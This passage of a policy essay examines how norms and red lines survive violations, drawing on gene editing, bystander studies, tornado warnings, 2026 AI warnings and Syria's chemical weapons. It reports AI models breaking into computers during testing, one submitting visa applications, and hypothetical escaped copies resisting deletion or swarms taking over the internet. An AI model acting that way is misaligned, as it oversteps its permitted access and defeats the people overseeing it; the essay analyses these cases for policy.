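In international relations, a norm is a shared standard of how states should behave. Panke and Petersohn (2012), in *Why Some Norms Disappear?*, argued that unpunished violations erode a norm. Percy and Sandholtz (2022), in *Why norms rarely die*, examined four norms that others had pronounced dead or dying, including those against torture and the use of mercenaries. They concluded that states had modified or replaced these norms, or that the norms had become obsolete. In their view, a norm can survive much non-compliance, so compliance is a poor measure of its strength.

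Part of the disagreement is about what makes a norm strong. *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025) reports that scholars who define strength differently have often reached competing conclusions. For a shared stopping point, compliance matters a great deal. Victims can still appeal to the ban on torture even when many governments break it. But if an AI company will hold back only when its rivals do, it gains little from a norm that they all endorse and half of them break.

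Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013), in *Things We Lost in the Fire*, distinguish disputes over how a norm applies from disputes over whether it is valid. If a government breaks the ban on torture but defends its conduct as a permitted exception, or if other governments condemn the violation, the norm may become stronger. A norm erodes when violations spread and people stop calling them violations, which is more likely once people dispute the norm's validity.

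One of their cases is the responsibility to protect, a principle UN members adopted in 2005. It calls for international action when a state fails to protect its people from mass atrocities. After a tropical storm hit Myanmar and its military rulers rejected foreign help, the French foreign minister wanted to apply the principle. Other governments refused, and the argument helped clarify that the principle does not generally cover natural disasters.

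The ban on commercial whaling, by contrast, lost standing. The International Whaling Commission passed a moratorium in 1982, and commercial whaling had stopped by the end of the decade, partly because the United States threatened sanctions. But the argument later shifted from how to apply the ban to whether it was justified.

*International Norm Disputes* (2023) compares these two cases with four others, including the slave trade. It concludes that norms usually stay robust when challengers dispute only how they apply, provided the dispute doesn't become permanent, and tend to weaken when challengers attack their core claims. In the contemporary cases, whether challengers went on to attack the norm itself depended on whether people thought international institutions were procedurally fair. An AI red line that a few governments wrote for everyone else could be open to this kind of attack.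 But governments may also attack a norm's validity because they have already decided to stop following it, in which case the attack is more a result of the norm's weakening than a cause of it.

Establishing that a violation happened can require an authority. *From Norm Violations to Norm Development* (Lesch, 2023) describes how European human rights bodies found in the 1960s and 1970s that Greece and the United Kingdom had violated the ban on torture and ill-treatment. Their decisions influenced the definition of torture in the 1984 UN convention, although they left the threshold for torture ambiguous. A ruling on the stray AI copy could clarify what counts as "outside" and whether a customer can give permission. If the companies have no one to make that ruling, each may draw its own conclusion.

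A precise line may be harder to repair than a vague one. *Norm challenges and norm death* (Panke and Petersohn, 2016) uses six case studies to examine what happens when a norm's challengers are stronger than its defenders. When circumstances change, a precise norm dies because nobody can reinterpret it to fit the new circumstances, while a vague norm in stable circumstances survives with a narrower scope. This is a problem for AI red lines, because precise lines are easier to coordinate on but the technology is changing quickly.

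### The gene-edited babies of 2018

In December 2015, scientists at an international summit in Washington discussed editing human embryos. A child born from an edited embryo could pass the changes on to their own children. The organisers declared that any clinical use would be irresponsible, according to the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018).

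Three years later, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twins had been born from embryos he had edited. The organisers of the second summit, meeting in Hong Kong that week, called the work "deeply disturbing" and a violation of international norms. But they rejected a blanket moratorium (WJCT, *Science Summit Denounces Gene-Edited Babies Claim, But Rejects Moratorium*). They instead wanted to define a "translational pathway" towards clinical use (BioCentury, *Summit committee issues call to define path to clinical germline editing*, 2018), which left open the possibility of moving the line.

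In December 2019, a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan, about $430,000. Xinhua's *He Jiankui jailed for illegal human embryo gene-editing* (2019) also reported that two colleagues were convicted and that a third edited baby had been born. Scientific American reported that the team had falsified regulatory paperwork and that all three men pleaded guilty.

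Several features of this crossing made the line more likely to survive. The man who crossed it was an associate professor with no government behind him. The whole field heard about the crossing, the condemnation and his sentence. He had also forged paperwork, which weakened any claim that he had a right to do what he did. Scientists could still tell an experiment on embryos in a dish from a pregnancy, so they did not need a new line.

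By 2026, the dispute had moved on to whether the line should exist. *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that researchers had edited human embryos at the single-cell stage and that other scientists feared this could lead to much more. *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) described a New York start-up, Origin Genomics, that wants to prove that the benefits of repairing disease-causing genes in embryos outweigh the risks, and thinks it may be time to reconsider the ban. If Deitelhoff and Zimmermann are right, an open challenge like this threatens the line more than a secret violation by someone who later pleads guilty.

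We can't tell from this case whether the condemnation or the prison sentence did more to protect the line, because both happened. The line was also easier to keep than one on AI would be. Scientists who refused to edit embryos lost little when He Jiankui did it, and their hospitals did not have to copy him to stay in business. An AI developer that holds back while a rival goes ahead may lose its customers.

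### When a capability cannot be given up

Scientists could return to the line against starting pregnancies with gene-edited embryos after He Jiankui crossed it, because the line forbids an act and each new pregnancy requires a new decision. A line on AI capability is harder to restore. A developer that trains a model able to design its own successor can delete the model, but its staff will still know how they built it, and its rivals may have learned that it can be done.

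The developer therefore can't offer its rivals a full return to how things were. In the confidence model, a company could restore restraint by holding back for one round and hoping its rival would do the same. If the rival can't give up what it has gained, there may be no later rounds of mutual restraint to make that sacrifice worthwhile.

A company may also lose more by being left behind. If holding back alone brings a loss of 5 instead of a payoff of 0, the company needs to be more than 80 percent confident that its rival will hold back too. A fall in confidence from 90 percent to 70 would then lead it to stop holding back, which the same fall would not have done before.

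In the chain-reaction model, permanent crossings accumulate. Granovetter's simplest version doesn't let rioters go home, so it describes AI capabilities better than it describes riots. Suppose that in the group where only one developer crossed, there is a 10 percent chance each year that another reaches the capability by accident. This is slightly more likely than not to happen within seven years, and the remaining eight then follow. If a developer could undo an accidental crossing before its rivals reacted, the number of developers across the line would return to one and the others would continue to hold back.

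Once several developers have a dangerous capability, they may still be able to agree on how to use it. Nuclear weapons are an encouraging precedent. The United States could not unlearn how to build them, and other countries learned too, yet the states that had them developed a tradition of not using them. AI developers whose models could all carry out serious cyberattacks might similarly agree never to let a model attack a real target without human approval.

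That line would be harder to hold than the nuclear one. A nuclear explosion is a single event that the whole world would notice, while a company could loosen its supervision gradually and in private. The developers would also have to find the new line quickly, perhaps while they were still arguing about the old one. They could name it in advance, but by Schelling's reasoning a known fallback would make the first line easier to cross.

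## The red line as a public alarm

Most people who hear that a stray copy has turned up abroad can't ban chip sales and don't run an AI company. A red line can still help them by making clear that the danger has increased. It can also let them know that everyone else has heard the same news, which matters because people often ignore signs of danger when they are unsure how others will react.

### The smoke-filled room

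In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley (1968) asked students to fill out a questionnaire in a small room, then let smoke in through a vent. Of the students who were alone, 75 percent reported the smoke, compared with only 10 percent of those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care.

The psychologists also tested eight groups of three students with no actors present. In five of the groups nobody reported the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make them cough. If each student had been as likely to act as a student alone, someone would have reported it in about 98 percent of the groups. Instead, each student tried to look calm while checking whether the others were worried, so everybody saw calm faces.

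Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, used this experiment in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) to explain what fire alarms do. He pointed out that an alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door. He couldn't remember ever leaving a building for an alarm when there was a real fire. People leave anyway, because the alarm makes the possible fire common knowledge and nobody will look foolish for walking out.

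An alarm provides evidence of danger and makes that evidence common knowledge, and it can do one well and the other badly. Smoke under a door is good evidence, but each person who sees it may wonder whether the others think there is danger.

Yudkowsky thought people in the smoky room were afraid of looking foolish, rather than doubtful about the fire. The interviews after the experiment suggest doubt played a part too. Students who had stayed said they had decided the smoke did not come from a fire. Some took it for steam or air-conditioning vapour, and two suggested it was a "truth gas" to make them answer honestly. The students may have been making excuses, but other people's calm may also have changed what they believed.

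Yudkowsky argued that nothing like a fire alarm exists for artificial general intelligence. A big invention can look distant even to the people about to make it. He gave the example of Enrico Fermi, who was 90 percent confident in 1939 that a uranium chain reaction was impossible and produced one three years later. In an essay quoted in MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017), Yudkowsky warned that people who wait for an unmistakable sign will not act "until it's too late to help much, in the best case".

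A red line is an attempt to create the missing alarm by agreeing in advance on what will count as one. A private list of warning signs doesn't do this, because other people haven't agreed to it. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay had expected a computer to master Go only when advanced AI was near, and became much more worried when it happened. Another reader asked who had ever said that mastering Go would be such a sign.

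A third reader objected that smoke is public too, and that people obey fire alarms because they have practised since childhood. If so, publishing a red line is not enough, and governments would also have to rehearse what they will do when somebody crosses it.

### How much a crossing reveals

How much a crossing should worry people depends on how often harmless systems also cross the red line. Suppose 100 of 2,000 new AI systems (5 percent) pose a serious danger, and 90 of those 100 cross the line.

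If 100 of 2,000 AI systems are dangerous, a system has a 5 percent chance of being dangerous before anyone checks whether it has crossed the red line. In this example, 90 of the dangerous systems cross. If 30 percent of the 1,900 harmless systems also cross, there are 570 false alarms, and the chance that a system that crossed is dangerous is 90 in 660, or about 14 percent. If only 5 percent of the harmless systems cross, there are 95 false alarms, and the chance is 90 in 185, or about 49 percent.

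In general, the chance of danger after a crossing is

p × h ÷ (p × h + (1 − p) × f),

where p is the chance of danger beforehand, h is the share of dangerous systems that cross the line and f is the share of harmless ones that do.

One way to reduce false alarms is to draw the line later, for example at a system that has copied itself and then resisted deletion. That line might catch only half of the dangerous systems but almost none of the harmless ones.

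| | Many false alarms | Few false alarms | Late line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous systems that cross | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Harmless systems that cross | 30% | 5% | 1% |
| Chance of danger after a crossing | 14% | 49% | 72% |
| Chance of danger if the system doesn't cross | 0.7% | 0.6% | 2.6% |

The late line gives the most convincing alarm, but half of the dangerous systems never set it off, and when one does, there may be little anyone can still do.

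A weak alarm can still be worth acting on. Suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion and would prevent $10 billion of damage if the system is dangerous. The measure is worth paying for if the chance of danger is above 10 percent. Before any crossing, the chance is 5 percent, so the money is better spent elsewhere. After a crossing, the chance is 14 percent even for the line with many false alarms, so the measure is worthwhile.

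A second test can strengthen a weak alarm. If another test with the same error rates also indicates that the system has crossed the line, the chance of danger rises from 14 percent to about 32 percent. This assumes that the two tests fail for different reasons. If both misclassify a customer's backup as an escape, the second test adds no evidence.

Nobody knows these percentages for AI. Researchers can count how many systems cross a line, but they can't yet say how many of those are seriously dangerous. Two experts who agree that a system has crossed a line may therefore draw very different conclusions. The calculation at least shows that they should be arguing about how often a harmless system would have done the same.

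### What people learn when nobody responds

The calculation doesn't include what governments do after a crossing. If a crossing on Monday means there is a 49 percent chance that a system is dangerous, and ministers have done nothing by Friday, the chance is still 49 percent.

People may not see it that way, because they may assume that officials know something they don't. Suppose they believe that officials investigate every crossing in private and respond to 80 percent of the dangerous ones but only 20 percent of the harmless ones. Officials would then leave alone 18 of the 90 dangerous systems across the line and 76 of the 95 harmless ones, so people would infer that a system left alone has only a 19 percent chance of being dangerous.

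That is reasonable if the officials have investigated. If they have done nothing because of lobbying or a gap in the law, their inaction is not evidence about the system, and the chance should stay at 49 percent. The public is then like the student sitting with two actors, reassured by people who were never going to react. Officials could avoid this by stating whether they have investigated and what they found.

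An unanswered alarm can also stop people from acting on the next one even if they believe it. Suppose each of the ten ministers who learned of the stray copy will propose a chip ban only if at least five others seem likely to support it. If nobody proposes anything in the month after the hosting firm's press conference, each minister learns that the other nine heard and did nothing, and that the other nine saw him or her do nothing too.

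A second copy is just as strong a sign of danger as the first. But the publicity that should have helped the ministers act together the first time has made their passivity common knowledge. Each minister now expects the others to stay silent, so the news no longer makes it safe to speak. A minister could undo some of the damage by announcing after the first crossing that he or she will support a ban next time, even if it is too late for a ban on the first company.

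### Tornado warnings and false alarms

Weather researchers have studied whether people stop listening to warnings that are often wrong. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings in recent decades have been false alarms.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where more of the recent warnings had been false. Expected deaths were 12 to 29 percent higher where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher. The study adjusted for other influences but did not measure whether people took shelter.

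Survey results are less consistent. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor and colleagues, 2015) found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) used four surveys of more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States and found no such relationship. Residents there overestimated how accurate warnings were, and those who believed false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter.

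The evidence suggests that false alarms can do harm but don't reliably make people stop listening. People may be quicker to dismiss AI alarms. Sheltering from a tornado takes a few minutes, while halting an AI project can cost billions, so people have a stronger motive to find a reason to ignore an AI warning. Everyone can also see by the next morning whether a tornado came. If an AI system crosses a red line and nothing terrible happens for a year, some people will call it a false alarm and others will say the danger is still growing.

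The tornado studies also deal with a different problem from the ministers' silence. They concern people who stop responding to warnings after false alarms, and who therefore need a more accurate alarm. An alarm that ministers ignore may already be correct, and making it more accurate won't help people who believe it but expect nobody else to act.

### Manheim and von Wendt

In early 2026 David Manheim, a researcher who works on AI policy and catastrophic risks, argued that companies had already crossed most of the commonly proposed AI red lines. Some earlier proposals had treated letting AI act online by itself as clearly off limits, and companies now sell that ability as a product. Manheim observed that crossing a line tended to lead to arguments over definitions rather than changes in behaviour. He thought people should enforce red lines or stop drawing them, because each ignored line makes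 the next less useful. He feared that if an AI-assisted chemical attack killed dozens of people, the public would see it as just one more crossed line.

Karl von Wendt, a German writer who had proposed AI red lines in 2022, agreed that a line is useless if nobody respects it. But he didn't think it would help to stop drawing them, since ignoring or moving a line is itself a signal. He argued that the failure of past red lines shows only that people need to do more to agree on them, just as murders don't show that criminal law is pointless. He also thought of a red line as a rule about what developers may do, while Manheim worried about how people would react to an event. Von Wendt accepted, though, that too many ignored lines could make people numb.

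Both arguments can be right, because they concern different information. People learn from what von Wendt calls a signal about the companies and governments that ignored the line, but nothing more about how dangerous the system is. A voter who learns that a company ignored its own limit may reasonably want a law, even if the system turns out to be harmless.

But people learn less from each new silence. In the earlier example, one silence that was hard to excuse cut the chance that the issuer was firm from 50 percent to 10. A second would cut it to about 1 percent, and a third would make almost no difference. By then people are almost sure the issuer is weak, but the habit of ignoring alarms may still be getting stronger. So von Wendt's argument works best for the first few ignored lines, and Manheim's gets stronger as more are ignored.

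Manheim's advice has a drawback too. If scientists stop drawing lines until governments are ready to enforce them, the public loses an alarm that might have led governments to prepare. A better compromise would be to draw fewer lines and place them where harmless systems would rarely cross them.

### The warnings of 2026

A series of public warnings between June and September 2026 tested whether an alarm about AI could work in practice.

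The first major warning came from Anthropic on 4 June, when it wrote that AI might soon design and build its own successors. Claude was already writing more than 80 percent of the code going into the company's systems. Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing development. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quoted the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who didn't think it was "a genuine call to slow down". Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public only days earlier, and some sceptics saw such warnings as a business strategy.

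In July, OpenAI and Anthropic reported break-ins by AI models during testing, and a similar case at Meta followed in August. Some observers replied that people had disabled some of the models' guardrails in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, according to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). Their reply suggests that the alarm may be false, because the incidents are weaker evidence of danger if a harmless model would also break into computers once someone removed its guardrails.

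On 29 July, more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that they "could be close to automating AI research" and that development might then outrun human control, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*. They wanted the US government to support international work on the tools that a slowdown would need. Fortune (2026) reported that they did not ask any company to slow down yet.

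Public warnings about AI became more frequent in September. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) called the summer's incidents "a warning shot to us all." BNN Bloomberg's *From hallucinating AI chatbots to wiping out humanity* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent.

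On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly to give work on preventing risks time to catch up. He warned that a more capable swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'* (Franzen, 2026) reported that Amodei had a three-part plan and that Anthropic would carry out the first part whatever its rivals did. OpenAI's Sam Altman joined the call for a slowdown the same day, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk of xAI joined that weekend.

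#### How good an alarm it was

A company leader's warning is hard to judge as evidence. An executive with shares to sell might describe the product as dangerously powerful whether or not disaster was near, which would mean a high false-alarm rate in the calculation. A warning is harder to dismiss when it requires the speaker to give something up, as a real slowdown would. Altman also announced that OpenAI would delay selling shares until it could make "confident safety decisions", though it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time.

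The September warnings did more to create common knowledge. In May, an employee who was privately worried could not be sure that colleagues at rival companies were too. By mid-September, more than a thousand people had signed a public statement, and three competing chief executives had, within one weekend, called for a slowdown. This made anyone else who wanted to speak up much less likely to look foolish.

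*What "RSI" means* (Scribner, 2026) reported that AI was leading about 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development work and taking some part in 90 percent. Critics saw this as a sign of progress in automating coding, not of approaching doom. There was no agreed line, so each reader had to decide whether 26 percent was a lot. If governments had agreed a year earlier to treat 25 percent as an alarm, critics could still have called it a false alarm, but everyone would have known that the line had been crossed.

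#### What governments did next

The heads of state called for control of AI models on 21 September, nine days after Amodei's essay. Besides proposing the new international institution, they asked companies to submit their models to mandatory testing before release and to independent evaluation, and asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. In *We must pressure AI companies*, a response from the Future of Life Institute, Mark Brakel (2026) welcomed the call as a first step but wanted binding oversight and immediate limits on self-improvement.

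President Trump announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in Washington on 29 September. His administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (part of Musk's SpaceX) signed it. The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and letting companies police themselves. Amodei signed but told reporters that it was only "a start".

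The accord had no dates until the White House published a list on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reported that each company had agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

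Auditors could make future alarms more credible. If an outsider with no financial stake in the company confirms that a model is dangerous, sceptics can't dismiss the finding as marketing. But the auditor would have to be free to publish it. A confidential report would give the board useful evidence but wouldn't create common knowledge outside the company.

#### Sequence and cause

These government actions followed the warnings, but the warnings may not have caused them, because the US government had begun to act earlier. By 6 June, before the July incidents and the September warnings, Trump had signed an order that lets national security agencies examine the most cyber-capable models before release if the companies agree. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) noted that the government gained no power to block a release. The accord is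 also voluntary.

The evidence that warnings or incidents had an effect is stronger for some actions than for others:

| Government action | Evidence of a link | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' statement, 21 September | The leaders cite AI systems' unauthorised access to real-world systems and the warnings of scientists and executives | They may have begun drafting before Amodei's essay appeared |
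| White House accord, 29 September | Basu describes it as Washington's response to a run of safety failures | Trump opposed a slowdown, and the government already favoured voluntary measures |
| US task force's first action, October | It followed a specific incident involving an Anthropic model | The action was a narrow one |
| Deadlines, 3 December | The task force agreed them with the companies that had signed the accord | They fill in the accord and may owe little to any new warning |

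The clearest link is in October. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reported that an incident had spurred the first action of the government's new AI task force. According to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that by 16 October the task force was telling companies to report incidents and warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The incident was far less serious than taking over the internet, but it had actually happened, was easy to understand, and involved the government's own systems.

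The warnings probably explain the timing of the accord better than its content. The company leaders had asked for a slowdown, and the White House responded with auditors and board meetings. Trump argued that slowing down would help China, and there is no sign that the warnings changed his mind. Governments can react quickly to an alarm and still choose the response they would have preferred anyway.

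The leaders' statement may have had some influence. Finland's communications minister said that a UN summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November had heeded it, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. But Finland's president was one of the statement's two initiators, so the minister had a reason to credit it with influence.

#### What the polls show

After the September warnings, many Americans were worried about AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported a poll in which 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast, 27 percent about right and 8 percent too slowly. About eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half considered it as important to compete with China, Trump's main reason for not slowing down. In another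 poll, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, Americans wanted to slow AI development but not to stop it.

These polls can't show that the warnings changed anyone's mind, since they describe opinion at one moment. Many Americans already wanted to slow AI development in August 2023, when the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, published a YouGov poll in which 72 percent of voters preferred to slow it down and 8 percent to speed it up. That poll's questions differed from the later ones, so the figures don't show that worry has fallen either.

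A published poll can create some common knowledge. A person who thinks AI is moving too fast learns that most other people agree, and politicians learn that their rivals have seen the same numbers. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes Team Human, a new public campaign demanding an international agreement to slow AI down. A campaign like this can show people that others are also willing to act, which they can't learn from a poll about the pace of AI.

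The polls offer some support to both Manheim and von Wendt. In the survey that Ortutay and Sanders reported, 67 percent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. One respondent, a science teacher in Utah, complained that the government was "just going to allow these companies to do whatever they want". She was angry about the lack of regulation, as von Wendt would hope, but she also seemed to expect it to continue, which is what worries Manheim. To find out which reaction is more common, pollsters would have to ask the same people before and after a warning whether they expect anyone to act on the next one.

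## Syria's chemical weapons: one line, three jobs, several crossings

AI red lines are too new for anyone to know what years of unanswered crossings would do to them. The line that President Barack Obama drew in 2012 against chemical weapons in Syria has a much longer record. It threatened the Syrian government, repeated a ban that nearly every other government already observed, and gave the public a way to tell that the war had become worse. For long periods the threat did not stop the attacks, but most governments kept observing the ban.

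### From the red line to the missile strikes

On 20 August 2012, a reporter asked Obama about using the American military in Syria. Obama said he had not ordered it, but that his calculus would change if he saw "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized". ABC News' *President Obama's 'Red Line'* (2013) pointed out that he had left the consequences unclear. PolitiFact (2013) thought they were clear enough, because the question was about military force. The Syrian government could therefore guess what kind of response to expect, but not how large an attack would trigger it.

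*Nowhere to Hide* (Schneider and Lütkefend, 2019) dates the first credible report of a chemical attack to 23 December 2012, in Homs. More followed in the spring. In June 2013 the White House said that President Bashar al-Assad's forces had used chemical weapons, including the nerve agent sarin, "on a small scale" several times, but it did not order a strike.

On 21 August 2013, Syrian forces fired rockets filled with sarin into Ghouta, a suburban area outside Damascus. The attack killed an estimated 1,400 people, according to *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026). UN investigators had arrived in the country only days earlier to look into the previous attacks.

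Obama said the United States should respond with force, then decided to ask Congress first. Richard Price, a political scientist who wrote a history of the chemical weapons taboo, recounts on the website Good Authority that Secretary of State John Kerry then indicated Assad could avoid an attack by giving up his chemical weapons within a week. Russia, Assad's ally, took up the idea, Price writes, and Syria agreed to join the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons, and to let inspectors in.

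By April 2014, Syrian helicopters were dropping chlorine on villages in the north. In April 2017, the government used sarin in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and three days later the United States fired cruise missiles at a Syrian airbase. In April 2018, chlorine killed at least 43 people in Douma, outside Damascus. The United States, Britain and France struck government sites a week later.

| Episode | What followed | Kind of crossing |
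|---|---|---|
| Smaller attacks, December 2012 to August 2013 | Argument over the evidence, then no strike after the White House confirmed the use of sarin | Disputed, then ignored |
| Ghouta, August 2013 | No strike, but Syria gave up the weapons it declared | Answered in part |
| Chlorine attacks from 2014 | Investigations that blamed the Syrian government in 2016, but no strike | Disputed, then ignored |
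| Khan Shaykhun, April 2017 | American missile strike | Answered in full |
| Further attacks, April 2017 to March 2018 | No strike | Ignored |
| Douma, April 2018 | American, British and French strikes | Answered in full |

Some of these labels are debatable. Obama's phrase "a whole bunch" meant he could say that the
small amounts of sarin used in the earliest attacks did not count. The 2017 strike was a full response only when measured against what Obama had implied, because President Trump had made no such threat before the Khan Shaykhun attack. Days before that attack, his Secretary of State had said that the Syrian people would decide Assad's status.

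Ghouta is the hardest crossing to classify. Obama had by then publicly called for military action, but the strike did not happen. Still, someone who thinks the threat was meant to get rid of the weapons could call the deal a better response than the strike. Price argued that the deal removed far more of them than bombing would have.

None of the episodes was a clear case of avoidance, since nobody rewrote the line. Obama came closest in September 2013, when he said, "I didn't set a red line, the world set a red line." His statement left the line unchanged but shifted responsibility for enforcing it.

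### Did the threat deter Assad?

Schneider and Lütkefend, of the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin, collected 498 reports of chemical attacks in Syria. They kept a report only if at least one highly reliable source or two independent secondary sources supported it, and they graded the better-supported ones higher. That left 336 attacks, of which they attributed 98 percent to Assad's forces and the rest to the Islamic State group. About 90 percent of the 336 attacks came after August 2013. The institute later raised the total to 349 attacks, out of 519 reports.

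The 90 percent figure sounds like proof that Assad's forces ran wild once Obama held back. However, the period after August 2013 was also much longer than the period before it:

| Attacks on Schneider and Lütkefend's list | December 2012 to August 2013 | September 2013 to April 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the period | 8 months | 55 months |
| All attacks | 37 | 299 |
| Attacks per month | About 4.5 | About 5.4 |
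| Attacks with sarin | 10 | 7 |

The monthly rate of attacks rose by about a fifth. That figure may overstate the increase, because Schneider and Lütkefend describe reporting before Ghouta as haphazard and probably missed a larger share of the early attacks than of the later ones. The threat failed to stop the attacks, but these numbers are poor evidence that the lack of a strike caused a surge.

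The use of sarin fell sharply. It may have fallen further than the table suggests, because the list does not identify the chemical used in 24 of the 37 early attacks. The drop matters because sarin is far more lethal than chlorine. Medical workers and rescuers counted 188 direct deaths and more than 5,000 injuries from chlorine over the whole war, while the sarin attack on Ghouta alone killed an estimated 1,400 people.

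#### The deal as a success of the threat

Under Schelling's distinction between deterrence and compellence, the threat failed to deter the attack on Ghouta but then helped to compel Assad to hand over weapons he already had. Syria had stayed out of the convention for years, arguing that it needed a chemical arsenal as long as Israel was thought to have a nuclear one. According to Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*, it joined within a month of Ghouta to avoid the threatened airstrikes. The list also has no attacks between 29 August and 22 December 2013, its longest gap.

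The handover was real but incomplete. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention's inspections, has confirmed that all the chemicals Syria declared and removed in 2014 were destroyed, along with all 27 declared production sites. But the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) says the declaration was never accurate or complete. More than 100 other places may have been involved in the programme. In May 2026, seventeen months after Assad fell, inspectors found dozens of hidden bombs and rockets. Some of the bombs matched those used at Khan Shaykhun, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*.

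Assad therefore gave up a great deal to avoid a strike, and kept enough to use sarin again.

#### Why chlorine continued

The deal did little about chlorine, which is easy to buy because cities need it to purify water. When rebels advanced in Hama province in April 2014, government helicopters carried out at least 43 chlorine attacks in three months. Governments referred the attacks to investigators. Schneider and Lütkefend think Assad learned from this that Obama had used the red line to stay out of the war rather than to enter it. In their view, one salvo at his helicopters would have seriously weakened both his chemical and his conventional bombing.

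They may be right, but the deal had made a strike more awkward, because a government that gives up a threat in exchange for a concession risks losing the concession if it makes the threat again. Syria's declared chemicals were still leaving the country that spring, and an attack might have stopped the shipments.

Price thought the lack of a response to chlorine had "no doubt encouraged" Assad to go on using it, and that growing confidence might explain the return to sarin in 2017. The record after the 2017 strike fits his view of chlorine. The list has 38 more attacks before Douma, the first only 15 days after the strike, and it identifies none of them as sarin. Assad's forces behaved as if the Americans would punish sarin but tolerate chlorine, and for a year that was correct.

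Schneider and Lütkefend concluded that the strikes of 2017 and 2018 had restored deterrence, since they knew of no sarin attacks after the first and no chlorine attacks after the second. But they were writing only ten months after the attack on Douma. Another explanation for the lack of attacks is that Assad's forces had run out of targets in the area where they had used the weapons most. Of the 39 attacks between the two strikes, counting Douma, 33 were in or around Damascus. Douma was the last rebel-held town there, and it surrendered the day after it was attacked.

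The gain from crossing had also been unusually large. *Beyond Obama's Red Lines* (2019), from the German research institute SWP, says that Assad's planners saw chemical weapons as ordinary battlefield tools, not as a last resort. A government fighting for survival will accept the loss of an airbase if the weapon helps it win. Under the earlier condition for deterrence, p × C > G, even a certain strike fails to deter if C is the loss of one airbase and G is winning the war.

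### Did other governments keep to the line?

The fear in 2013 was that chemical weapons would spread. Obama asked what message it would send "if a dictator can gas hundreds of children to death" and face no consequences.

Price did not think the message had reached many people. In April 2017 he wrote that there was "not a stampede of would-be violators waiting in the wings". Only four states remained outside the convention, and Syria itself had joined. Everyone accused of using the weapons denied it, including the Islamic State, whereas some governments had openly challenged the ban on torture. The denials matter because research on other norms suggests that a norm is in more danger when violators claim a right to break it.

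Price (2013) had already argued that the reaction to Ghouta was strengthening the taboo. In *Syria and the Chemical Weapons Taboo*, Price (2019) considered the nature of the violations, how others reacted, whether belief and practice matched, and how far institutions carried out the ban. He again found no overall erosion of the taboo.

Governments on the UN Security Council agreed on the rule against chemical weapons, and even on looking for violators, until investigators blamed a government that Russia protected. The Council voted unanimously in 2013 to disarm Syria and in 2015 to set up a joint investigation with the OPCW. In 2016 the investigators blamed the Syrian government for at least three attacks. Russia rejected their findings and used its veto, often joined by China, to protect Syria from UN sanctions or force. In November 2017 it vetoed the renewal of the investigation.

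In 2018 the OPCW's members created a team of their own to identify who was responsible. According to SIPRI's *Countering the Use of Chemical Weapons in Syria* (2019), this came "at the price of increased polarization among member states". In 2020 the organisation gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons, and Syria did nothing. In 2021 the members suspended some of Syria's rights under the treaty. In July 2026, with a new government in Syria, they restored those rights by consensus (Eyon, *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support*, 2026).

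#### The case that the taboo weakened

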